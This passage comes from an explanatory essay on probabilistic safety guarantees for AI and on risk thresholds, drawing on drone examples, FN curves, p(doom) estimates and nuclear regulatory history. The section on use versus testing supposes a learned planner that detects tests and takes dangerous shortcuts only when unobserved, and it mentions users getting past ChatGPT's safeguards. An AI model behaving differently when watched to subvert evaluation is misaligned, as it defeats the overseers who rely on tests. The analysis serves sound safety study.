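Jewson explains that credible intervals are also confidence intervals when the model is correct and data are plentiful, but that this no longer holds when the model is misspecified. In the gust example, a 95% credible interval for the standard deviation would contain the true value in only about 78% of large datasets. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) warns that coverage can be arbitrarily far from the advertised level. Raising the likelihood to a power below 1 can repair coverage by making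 the developers learn more slowly from the data. A power of 0.4 would restore 95% coverage for the standard deviation. But the bound from 10,000 records would rise only to 2 in a billion, because the repair widens the developers' belief around the wrong curve. A model with heavier tails would help much more.

If two false theories fit equally well, the developers may still end up sure of one of them. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives an example with two equally bad theories. However many observations there are, there is a more than 32% chance that the log-likelihood ratio favors one theory or the other by more than half the square root of the number of observations. With 10,000 observations, that means odds of more than a trillion to one. *Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution* describes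 a similar problem in reconstructing evolutionary trees. When the candidate trees are nearly equally right or wrong, large amounts of data can make an analysis increasingly certain of an incorrect result.

*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) therefore argues that analysts must check their models using methods other than Bayesian updating. For instance, the fitted bell curve implies a gust above 20 metres per second about once in 3.5 million records. The developers would find about four such gusts in their first 10,000 records, and should then drop the bell curve. This kind of check works only for conditions that the records cover.

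### Errors in the world model, the specification and the proof

A verified system can fail even though its developers did most of the work correctly. Where the error lies determines who could find it.

| Location of the error | Example for the drone | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| World model | It leaves out ice on the sensors | Observations that the model makes very unlikely |
| Specification | "No collision" allows the drone to drop its load on a road | People who examine what the specification permits |
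| Proof | The verifier treats rounded computer arithmetic as exact | An independent check of the proof and its rules |

Of the errors that Ord and colleagues describe, inadequate theories and models both produce errors in the world model, while calculation errors are errors in the proof. Their scheme omits mistaken specifications because everyone agrees that destroying the Earth would be a catastrophe, but "harm" from an AI system is much harder to define.

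Suppose each of the three parts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious error. The guarantee then has about a 3 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and perfect proof checking would reduce that only to about 2 in 1,000. Ammann similarly argues that as AI systems take over producing proofs on a large scale, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still examine carefully.

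A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives an example of a specification that nobody knows how to write. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but it is far harder to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server through a series of innocent-looking requests. The specification for the second proof would have to describe every way the rest of the world could break.

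### When use differs from testing

A world model can also be right during testing and wrong afterwards. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they get used to them, and that powerful AI will create new situations. Suppose none of the drone's 10,000 test flights encountered ice, but 2% of its flights in service do, and one icy flight in 20 ends in a crash. Ice alone then causes a crash on 1 flight in 1,000, more than three times the 95% confidence bound.

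Attackers make the difference larger because they choose the conditions. If the controller fails on one sensor pattern in a trillion, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds the pattern can use it on every flight. Dalrymple and colleagues note that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although OpenAI had tested it for months.

A learned system may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that testing can't easily rule out a system that looks for features unique to tests in order to subvert the evaluation. Suppose the drone's route planner takes dangerous shortcuts only when it detects no test equipment, and these cause a crash on 1 in 100 of those flights. It never crashes in tests, so the 95% upper bound on the crash rate falls from 3 in 10,000 after 10,000 test flights to 3 in a million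 after a million. The true rate without test equipment is still 1 in 100, so the extra tests make the guarantee more misleading.

Tests can mislead even if the planner fails to recognise some of them. If it recognises 99% of tests, about 100 of the 10,000 flights show its real behaviour, and there is still a 37% chance that none of those 100 ends in a crash. Records from ordinary service avoid this problem, but operators can collect them only by exposing people to the risk.

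### How search finds the checker's mistakes

Even a planner that behaves the same everywhere can get a dangerous route past a good checker if it searches hard enough. Suppose 1 in 10,000 possible routes is dangerous, and the checker approves every safe route and rejects 99% of the dangerous ones. A route drawn at random from the approved ones then has about a one in a million chance of being dangerous.

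Now suppose the planner examines N random routes and flies the fastest one that the checker approves. Dangerous routes cut close to power lines, which makes them faster than any safe route. The planner will therefore choose a dangerous route whenever the checker wrongly approves at least one. If the checker's errors are independent, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ᴺ.

| Routes examined | Chance that the chosen route is dangerous |
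|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

The checker is equally accurate in every row, and the planner selects routes for speed, not for their ability to deceive the checker. Developers who tested the checker on random routes would correctly measure its error rate but would not discover the 63% risk in the bottom row. A checker that caught 99.99% of dangerous routes would reduce that risk to 1%, but a planner that examined 100 million routes would bring it back to 63%. The effect depends on a link between danger and the planner's objective. If dangerous routes were no faster than safe ones, the risk would stay at one in a million however many routes the planner examined.

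Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a related result about AI systems that pursue a fixed objective defined by outcomes. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and catastrophe results from the system's competence. In their example, an electricity company's coding agent is rewarded based on the number of outages and on passing simulated tests. An incompetent agent would struggle to get even one code change accepted, so it would be unlikely to damage the grid.

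Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. For the drone, a limit of 1,000 routes would keep the risk at 1 in 1,000 and still allow a much better choice than a random route. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a proponent of such guarantees, suggests a stricter limit. The AI would have to prove that its solution is the only correct one, so it could only give that answer or none. Few practical tasks have a single acceptable answer, but developers can also limit how many answers the AI may choose from.

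### Wider sets, monitors and allowances

Developers can reduce the chance that their model is wrong by assuming less. They can use a set of possible gust distributions, called a credal set, instead of a single one. A worst-case guarantee over that set holds if the true distribution is anywhere in it. The table assumes that the developers know the average and standard deviation exactly.

| Assumption about the gusts | Probability of a gust above 22 metres per second |
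|---|---|
| Bell curve | 1 in a billion |
| Symmetric, with a single peak | At most 1 in 162 |
| None | At most 1 in 37 |

The last two bounds are correct, since the true probability is 1 in 10,000, but either would probably keep the drone on the ground. Developers can get a more useful bound only by adding assumptions, and each assumption again risks excluding the truth. The proponent's reply gives the example of a DNA synthesiser that could refuse to make any virus with a protein that might help it enter a human cell. This rule wouldn't require a simulation of the whole body, but it would also block some useful gene therapies.

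Run-time monitors address the other term in the formula, P(X | not A), by limiting the damage when the model is wrong. They compare incoming observations with the model's predictions and hand control to a simpler backup if the two disagree. An alarm set at 20 metres per second would almost never sound if the bell curve were right. In reality, about 4 flights in 10,000 meet a gust that strong, and on about three of those four the gust stays below 22 metres per second. The developers would therefore probably discover their mistake before losing a drone, but the first alarm has about a one in four chance of coming on a flight that crashes.

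As Dalrymple and colleagues note, the backup must be trustworthy too. One design requires the main controller to stay in states from which the backup can recover, so the verifier only has to check a couple of steps ahead. A monitor also can't help if the first visible sign of an error comes too late, or if no sensor measures what has gone wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a lower bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ on the probability of safety over n steps, where ε is the chance of a model error at each step. The bound is cautious because it counts every error as a failure, though many are harmless. It can also be too pessimistic about long flights. If one mistake about ice would affect all 1,000 steps of a flight, a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step may mean little more than a 1 in 10,000 chance for the whole flight, rather than the roughly 1 in 10 the bound gives.

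Justifying ε is difficult. A guarantee of 0.999999 over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about one in a billion. Even if every step were an independent test of the model, showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion steps without an error, or 3 million flights. With an ε of 0.0001, verifying only ten steps at a time raises the bound for each stretch to 0.999, but the bound over 100 consecutive stretches is again 0.90 unless a monitor catches errors between them.

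### The dispute over formal guarantees

Critics of formal guarantees object that proving something about a model does not prove it about the world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that using a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather ask directly what could go wrong. He adds that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. He thinks proving that synthetic DNA is harmless to people would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

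Agustín Martínez Suñé, who defends the approach, answers that a specification can include probabilities of harm, so the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero. Other defenders stress that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify instead of trying to verify existing ones. Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. But a guarantee needs a model that people can inspect, and such an AI might not hold its knowledge in that form.

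Proponents of such guarantees reply most generally that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to people who prefer testing, since test flights support a bound only if they are representative. But it doesn't show that the assumptions are reliable enough to support the claimed probability. If a flawed assumption adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, that is small compared with a tester's claimed crash rate of below 3 in 10,000, but it is 10,000 times an engineer's claimed rate of one in a billion.

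When a safety guarantee depends on a model, run-time monitoring is useful because the model may be wrong. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee, which is a fair criticism of anyone who claims certainty.

The two sides disagree less about software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified programs, though not as a substitute for other safety work. In reply, the proponent concedes that the approach is unpromising for chatbots and says it suits systems that people already understand well, such as electrical grids. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple named a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a first demonstration. A firewall's world model consists largely of programming rules and network protocols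 that people wrote, although the proof still depends on the hardware working as described.

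## How small a probability of catastrophe is small enough

Even with a proof that the drone crashes on only one flight in a million, a regulator still needs a risk threshold to decide whether to let it fly. A risk threshold is a level of probability and severity above which a risk is unacceptable. Many regulators set one threshold for the danger to any single person and another for accidents that kill many people at once.

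### Individual risk, societal risk and the FN curve

Individual risk is the probability, usually per year, that a particular person dies in an accident. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, calculates it as

individual risk = P(accident) × P(death | accident).

If a drone crashes into a certain street with probability 1 in 1,000 a year, and such a crash kills a given resident with probability 1 in 1,000, the resident's individual risk is one in a million a year.

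The risk to each person doesn't depend on how many people are exposed, but the expected number of deaths does. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a death through technical failure. If 1,000 people buy the car, it kills one person a century on average. If 10 million buy it, it kills an average of 100 people a year.

Societal risk is the probability of accidents that kill several people. Engineers show it with an FN curve, which plots the number of deaths, n, against F(n), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill n or more people:

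F(n) = the sum of fᵢ over all accidents i with nᵢ ≥ n.

Here fᵢ is the yearly frequency of accident i, and nᵢ is the number of people it kills. A limit line sets a maximum for every n:

F(n) ≤ C / n^α.

C is the highest permitted frequency of accidents that kill anyone, and α now stands for how steeply the limit falls as the death toll rises. The Netherlands uses a C of 0.001 and an α of 2 to assess sites such as chemical plants.

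Suppose a drone depot can have two kinds of fatal accident. In the first, a drone falls into a crowd and kills 10 people, with a frequency of 8 in a million per year. In the second, a drone hits a fuel tank and kills 100 people, with a frequency of 0.05 in a million per year.

| Deaths, n | Depot's F(n), per million years | Dutch limit (α = 2) | Limit with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 8.05 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
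| 10 or more | 8.05 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 or more | 0.05 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000 or more | 0 | 0.001 | 1 |

The depot is below the Dutch line. If the fuel-tank accident were three times as frequent, the depot would exceed the limit for 100 deaths, although its total frequency of fatal accidents would barely change.

### Why large accidents might need a stricter limit

If α is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times as rare, and if α is 2, it has to be 100 times as rare. TU Delft attributes the steeper line to public aversion to large accidents, since people may regard 1,000 deaths in one explosion as worse than 1,000 separate deaths on the roads.

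*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) discusses an example from Cass Sunstein that supports this view. One problem will certainly kill 200 people, another has an even chance of killing 400, and a third has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million. The expected number of deaths is 200 in each case. Sunstein would give priority to the third, because losing about two-thirds of the population of the United States would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people.

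But most people don't show this aversion when researchers ask them to choose. In 13 of the 19 survey results that Rheinberger and Treich list, people preferred the option with the greater risk of many deaths together. In three they preferred the other option, and three were mixed. The choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. Wording also affected people's choices. In an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 78% preferred a gamble to 400 certain deaths, but 72% preferred the certain option when the question described it as saving 200 lives.

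Sometimes it is even better for deaths to happen at the same time. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. Each person's chance of survival is the same however they split up, but flying together nearly removes the risk that some of them will be left to grieve for the others.

Limit lines also have a logical problem, whatever their slope. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) illustrates it with a limit of 1/n. One system has an accident that kills 10 people every ten years, and another has an accident that kills 100 every century. Both are exactly at the limit. If an assessor treats them as one system and adds their limits, the combined frequency reaches only 55% of what is allowed, although the danger has not changed. *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for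 Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) recommends minimising average harm instead.

Average harm can still rise faster than the number of deaths if a large disaster also destroys hospitals, governments or the food supply. Harm also depends on more than the death toll. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* argues that an accident with few victims can matter enormously if it signals worse ones to come. So the best argument for extra caution about extinction rests on what would be lost besides the victims' lives, rather than on a general rule about large accidents.

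### Converting between units

A limit can look strict or lenient depending on its units. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to about 1% over a century. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people is 8,000 expected deaths.

| Limit on the risk of extinction | Chance over a century | Expected deaths over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 100 | 80 million |
| 1 in a million a year | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
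| 1 in 100,000 a century | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |

A limit on the risk per use also has to be converted into a risk over time. If people use an AI system a billion times a day, and each use independently has a one in a billion chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster on any given day is 63%.

The choice between individual and societal risk makes an even larger difference. If an AI system had a one in a million chance each year of killing everyone, each person's individual risk would also be one in a million a year. Many regulators use that figure as their limit for individual risk, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). But the Dutch line for societal risk, extended to 8 billion deaths, would allow a frequency of only about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year. The two limits differ by a factor of more than 10¹⁶, though nobody designed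 either one for extinction.

A limit must also specify how many systems share it. In TU Delft's formula, C is inversely proportional to the number of sites, and the Dutch value of 0.001 corresponds to 1,000 sites. Ten AI developers that each keep their risk just below 1 in a million a year would together impose a risk of about 1 in 100,000 a year. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Tiers* that debates about AI often focus on individual companies, while society bears the risk from all of them.

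Many AI developers instead consider marginal risk, the increase over some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they use different baselines. If a rule lets each new model add up to 10% to the risk from the models already available, ten releases can multiply the original risk by 2.6.

### Expected loss against expected benefit

One way to choose a limit is to compare what a technology might cost with what it might bring. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does this for people who are alive now. In the simplest version, they have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, either kills everyone immediately with probability x or raises their remaining life expectancy to 1,400 years, mainly by curing ageing. Launching it increases life expectancy if

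(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets a very different limit on "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. It calculates that a benevolent planner would accept a one-off risk of extinction only if it were below 0.28%. To avoid a 10% risk, the planner would give up 87.5% of the world's consumption every year.

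These limits differ by a factor of about 350, probably partly because the models value the benefits differently. Bostrom's simplest calculation counts the thousandth extra year of life as much as the first. In economic models, extra consumption is usually worth less to people as they become richer. Bostrom cites 2024 work by Jones in which the acceptable risk depends heavily on how fast that value falls, and is much higher if AI also reduces mortality.

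The main weakness of this approach is that it adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. Bostrom's inequality would also justify killing a random 97% of people to give the rest 1,400 years each, since 3% of 1,400 is 42. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom emphasises that the analysis leaves out factors that matter to an overall judgement.

### Consent, fairness and risks people already accept

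People accept much higher risks when they choose them. TU Delft expresses this as

individual risk < β × 1 in 10,000 a year,

where β (beta) depends on how voluntary and beneficial the activity is. It is 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving a car and 0.01 for living near a factory. The acceptable risk from climbing is therefore 10,000 times the acceptable risk from the factory. Most people have no say in whether a company trains a powerful AI system, so by this reasoning their limit should be nearer to the factory's.

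Forbidding a technology also imposes risks on people without their consent. Someone with a fatal disease may never have agreed to wait longer for an AI system that could help find a cure. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day. If every affected person had a veto, society could neither launch the technology nor ban it. Fairness is a strong argument for giving the public a part in the decision, but it doesn't by itself determine what probability of catastrophe is acceptable.

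Regulators more often copy numbers from elsewhere. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that compiles limits from fields such as bridge building and aviation, objects that many people tolerate a far higher probability of extinction than rules allow for a single death. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who thinks a 10% risk of extinction is acceptable, but it is much less useful for choosing an exact limit. Koessler and colleagues report that acceptable frequencies for accidents with 1,000 deaths range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year across industries and countries.

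The risks people accept now may also be poor evidence of what they would accept if they understood those risks. TU Delft says its method assumes that accident statistics result from society balancing costs and benefits. But people may drive because they have no bus, or live below a dam without knowing how often dams fail. Koessler and colleagues add that there may be no industry with benefits comparable to AI's, which could make it necessary to weigh AI's harms directly against its benefits.

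### No second chance, and the cost of waiting

When an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and engineers change the design. People can also tighten a risk limit that proved too lenient, but nobody could do so after extinction. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) therefore argues that developers should proceed slowly until the existential risk is negligible, for example below 0.001% per century.

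The case for a strict limit is stronger when the risk is repeated. If each new generation of AI carried a 1% risk of human extinction, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving 100 of them. Society couldn't tighten the limit after an extinction, so the limit has to be strict enough from the start.

The strongest reply is that waiting can be fatal too. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will eventually die of the disease without it. Delay could also leave humanity exposed to other existential risks that AI might help prevent.

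*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates how much risk delaying AI would remove and how much it would add. Another year of safety research might reduce the existential risk from AI by about 1%, while background dangers, such as asteroids, add 0.003% a year. On these estimates, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it adds. But the paper also considers one-off risks from other new technologies, which might be as large as the risk from AI. If they are, and AI could prevent them, developing AI faster might be safer overall.

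Whether delay is worthwhile depends heavily on whether we count the survival of people now alive or of humanity as a whole. Suppose the AI risk is 20% and a year's research would reduce it to 19%. On Bostrom's assumptions, about 2.5% of people now alive would die during that year. Those deaths would lower the average person's chance of a very long life by about 2 percentage points, while the safer AI would raise it by only 1. But the deaths would not end the species, so for humanity as a whole, the 1-point reduction in AI risk would far outweigh the 0.003% added by background dangers.

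### Future generations and tiny probabilities

Extinction would also prevent future people from being born. If a trillion people would otherwise be born, a one in a million risk of extinction means an expected loss of a million future lives, in addition to the 8,000 present ones. Bostrom recalls an argument from 2003 that, on this view, even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* similarly answers people who want to hurry towards a future in space that humanity might lose access to one galaxy for each year of delay, but could lose the whole cosmos through extinction.

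This reasoning has no natural stopping point. If the future could contain 10³⁰ people, a 10⁻²⁰ chance of losing it would outweigh the lives of everyone on Earth. Policy would then depend on probabilities that nobody can estimate. Rheinberger and Treich discuss a related problem in climate economics, where Martin Weitzman argued that cost–benefit analysis breaks down if the probability of extreme losses does not fall fast enough as the losses grow. Other economists have proposed ways to reduce the influence of such losses on the result.

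This objection does little to weaken concern about large risks. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading AI researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. A person can refuse to let a 10⁻²⁰ chance dominate a decision and still consider a 10% chance intolerable. The objection matters more when a developer claims to have reduced the risk to one in ten million and a critic demands one in ten billion for the sake of the distant future.

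### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues distinguish risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold might prohibit a model from raising the yearly probability of a terrorist attack with 1,000 deaths by more than 1 in 10,000. A capability threshold specifies what a model can do before its developer needs extra safety measures, and might require them once the model can guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure.

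Risk thresholds address the harm itself and allow a consistent standard for different dangers. Setting them in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it found was acceptable. But risk estimates for AI are unreliable, and a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low ones. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, although the same capability may be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

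Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Suppose 20 groups a year would attempt the attack, and a capable model would raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 1,000. The added risk would be about 2% a year. To meet the limit of 1 in 10,000, safeguards would have to stop 99.5% of the assistance. The company would then require safeguards of that strength for any model that reached this capability. An error in the assumed number of groups would cause an error in the required strength, which is one reason the researchers want the result to inform decisions rather than determine them.

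Experts largely share this caution. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked specialists to rate 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), and 166 took part (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025).

| Statement about thresholds | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Companies may downplay risks to stay below them | 1.44 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
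| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| A system that exceeds a risk threshold may never be deployed | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Participants gave moderate and almost equal support to three bases for risk thresholds: expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost–benefit analysis. They were neutral about basing them on the risks people accept in daily life. Schuett and colleagues note that they never asked directly whether thresholds were an appropriate tool, so the questions may have encouraged support for them.

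The survey didn't settle on a number, and later work has made only limited progress towards one. Caputo and colleagues propose tiers based on the probability and severity of harm. In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable, but they leave the real boundaries to society. For risks that may be too uncertain for useful numbers, such as loss of control over AI, they suggest describing scenarios instead. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) approach cyberattacks with Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of successive causes and effects.

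Company practice lags behind these proposals. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found in April 2026 that developers still mostly used capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 0% on whether it stated its risk tolerance in fully quantitative terms. That framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but gave no probability for any specific risk.

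### Frequency limits applied to beliefs

Older limits mostly concern events that recur. If 1,000 factories each average one serious accident every 10,000 years, a regulator should see about one accident every ten years, and can tighten the rules if there are more. AI has never caused human extinction, and nobody would be left to correct the estimate after the first case. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says that no scientific method can determine the odds, and describes p(doom) as a best guess.

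Extinction can happen only once, so a limit on p(doom) has to be a limit on someone's degree of belief, and whether a system meets it depends on whose belief is used. Suppose nine experts put the risk at one in a million and a tenth expert puts it at 10%. Their median estimate is one in a million, but their average is about 1%. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the system meets it using the median but exceeds it by a factor of about 100 using the average.

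Surveys can measure beliefs about the probability of catastrophe without showing that those beliefs are accurate. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gathered judgements from more than 270 experts, including probabilities of catastrophic harm for 2025–2030. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) argues that expert judgement may be the best evidence available, but that analysts should also express uncertainty in ways other than probability.

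Treating probabilities as beliefs rather than frequencies also affects how strict a limit can sensibly be. An aircraft part can have a failure rate of one in a billion even if nobody can prove it, but a careful person can rarely be that confident in a new technology, because the argument for its safety might be flawed, as Ord and colleagues described. A regulator who demanded one in a billion would therefore either approve nothing or encourage developers to submit numbers they couldn't justify. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* raises the second concern and favors abundant caution over perfectly calibrated estimates.

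Precision matters less when the estimated risk is far above the limit. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is 10% doesn't need a better estimate to conclude that it exceeds a limit of 0.28%, let alone one of 0.001% per century. A 10% risk would be acceptable only under a much more permissive standard, such as Bostrom's simplest calculation.

Better records could replace part of the belief with observed frequencies. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm. Suppose such data showed that AI systems escape their operators' control once a century. If 1 escape in 10 led to catastrophe, the risk would be 1 in 1,000 a year, but if only 1 in 10,000 did, it would be 1 in a million. The records would support the escape rate, but the fraction of escapes that lead to catastrophe would still be a matter of belief, and that fraction determines whether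 the system meets a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year.

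## How nuclear, aviation and space regulators have used such numbers

When American officials first tried to calculate how often nuclear reactors would melt down, no reactor of the kind they were studying had ever melted down. Aviation and space regulators also deal with accidents too rare for their frequency to be measured in advance. All three groups have adopted very small numbers, but the numbers apply to different things, and some are more binding than others.

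### A calculated chance of a meltdown

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors. Its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, calculated the probability of large reactor accidents and the harm they would do. Rasmussen's team broke each possible accident into smaller failures that engineers had seen before or whose probability they could estimate.

An event tree starts with one failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and follows what happens if each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of a safety system and works back to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails once in 100 attempts. If the two failures are independent, this sequence melts the core once in 100,000 years. The study added up thousands of such sequences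 and put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For 100 reactors, the chance of at least one core melt is about 1 in 200 a year.

The study gave an uncertainty factor of 5 in each direction, so the rate could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. It also compared reactors with other dangers, estimating a one-in-a-million chance each year that an accident at any of 100 plants would soon kill 1,000 or more people. A meteorite strike was about as likely to kill that many. The study left society to judge whether the risk was acceptable, so its numbers had no legal force.

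Three years later, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that nobody could tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were sure that a factor of 5 understated its uncertainty.

Their clearest example concerns control rods, which stop the chain reaction. The study estimated the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail to go in. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts, so if rods failed independently, all three would fail once in a trillion attempts. If one failure in 100 affected all the rods, they would fail together once in a million attempts. The study took the geometric mean of these two extremes, which is one in a billion. The ordinary average is about one in two million, or 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues found no good reason to prefer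 either average, and wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind".

Operating records suggested that the whole shutdown system was four to five times as likely to fail when needed as the study had estimated. In 659 reactor-years, operators had found one such system out of action, at a plant in Germany. If a fault of this kind goes unnoticed for two weeks on average, the system will fail about 6 of every 100,000 times it is needed.

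The reviewers considered degrees of belief necessary, and noted that the study had used them only for individual steps, never for the chance of a core melt as a whole. They objected that the study hid how much depended on these degrees of belief. The study had also examined only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. Some of those 98 lacked an automatic pump shutdown that, in one type of accident, reduced the calculated probability of a core melt by a factor of 10.

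Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* was more favourable about nuclear safety. It judged that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, but also found that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. The reviewers therefore agreed that the study had understated its uncertainty, even though they disagreed about the size of the risk.

In January 1979, the NRC told Congress that it no longer regarded the study's overall risk estimate as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). It instructed its staff not to use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision, though they could still use them to compare designs. The commission also supported wider use of the study's method.

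### Predicted and observed meltdowns

Ten weeks after that statement, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The Reactor Safety Study had already identified small leaks and human errors as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained in 1978 that the NRC's research and enforcement did not reflect this. The accident supported the study's ranking of dangers, though not necessarily its estimate of the total risk.

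By the time of the accident, American reactors had been running for roughly 500 reactor-years. At the study's estimate of 1 core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt in that time was 2.5%. At 1 in 4,000, the top of the study's range, it was 12%. The accident was evidence against the estimate, but one event could not refute it.

The United States has since accumulated about 5,000 reactor-years without another meltdown at a commercial plant. One meltdown in that time gives a 90% confidence interval from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 per reactor per year. The study's whole range falls within this interval, so half a century of experience is still too little to tell whether 1 in 20,000 was right.

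Worldwide, accidents have melted or destroyed the cores of five large power reactors in about 20,000 reactor-years, a rate of 1 in 4,000 reactor-years. But this rate includes Chernobyl, which had a design that the 1975 study did not cover, and three meltdowns at Fukushima caused by the same earthquake and tsunami. Counting Fukushima as one event reduces the rate to about 1 in 7,000. The 1975 study had concluded that earthquakes added almost nothing to the total risk, which Lewis and colleagues had found unconvincing.

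### Safety goals that average over belief

*Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001) traces the NRC's safety goals to recommendations a presidential commission made after Three Mile Island. The NRC began trying out a version in 1983 and adopted the final goals in 1986. For people who live near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. The same percentage applies to deaths from cancer. Many in the industry had wanted 1%.

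The Reactor Safety Study estimated an American's chance of dying in an accident at 1 in 1,600 a year, and 0.1% of that is 1 in 1.6 million. Calculating such a risk requires assumptions about wind, evacuation and radiation, so NRC staff also use a simpler benchmark, a core-damage rate of 1 in 10,000 a year.

The goals apply to mean values, which average over uncertainty about the failure rate. Poor knowledge of that rate can therefore count against a reactor. Suppose analysts' median estimate is 1 in 20,000, meaning the true rate is equally likely to be above or below it, and they describe their uncertainty with a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the rate by the same factor.

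| Range that contains the true rate with 90% probability | Mean core-damage rate | Below 1 in 10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 5 of the best guess | 1 in 12,400 | Yes |
| Within a factor of 50 of the best guess | 1 in 1,200 | No |

Wider uncertainty raises the mean because the high rates in the wider range add far more to the average than the low rates subtract. With satellite alarms, by contrast, poor data can lower the calculated risk. But the higher mean protects against poor knowledge only if analysts admit how uncertain they are, because understating the uncertainty lowers the mean.

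The goals also apply to risk averaged over time. NRC (1998) noted that risk can be much higher for short periods, such as when operators partly drain the cooling system during a shutdown. If the risk is 20 times its normal level for one week, the average for the year rises by only 37%.

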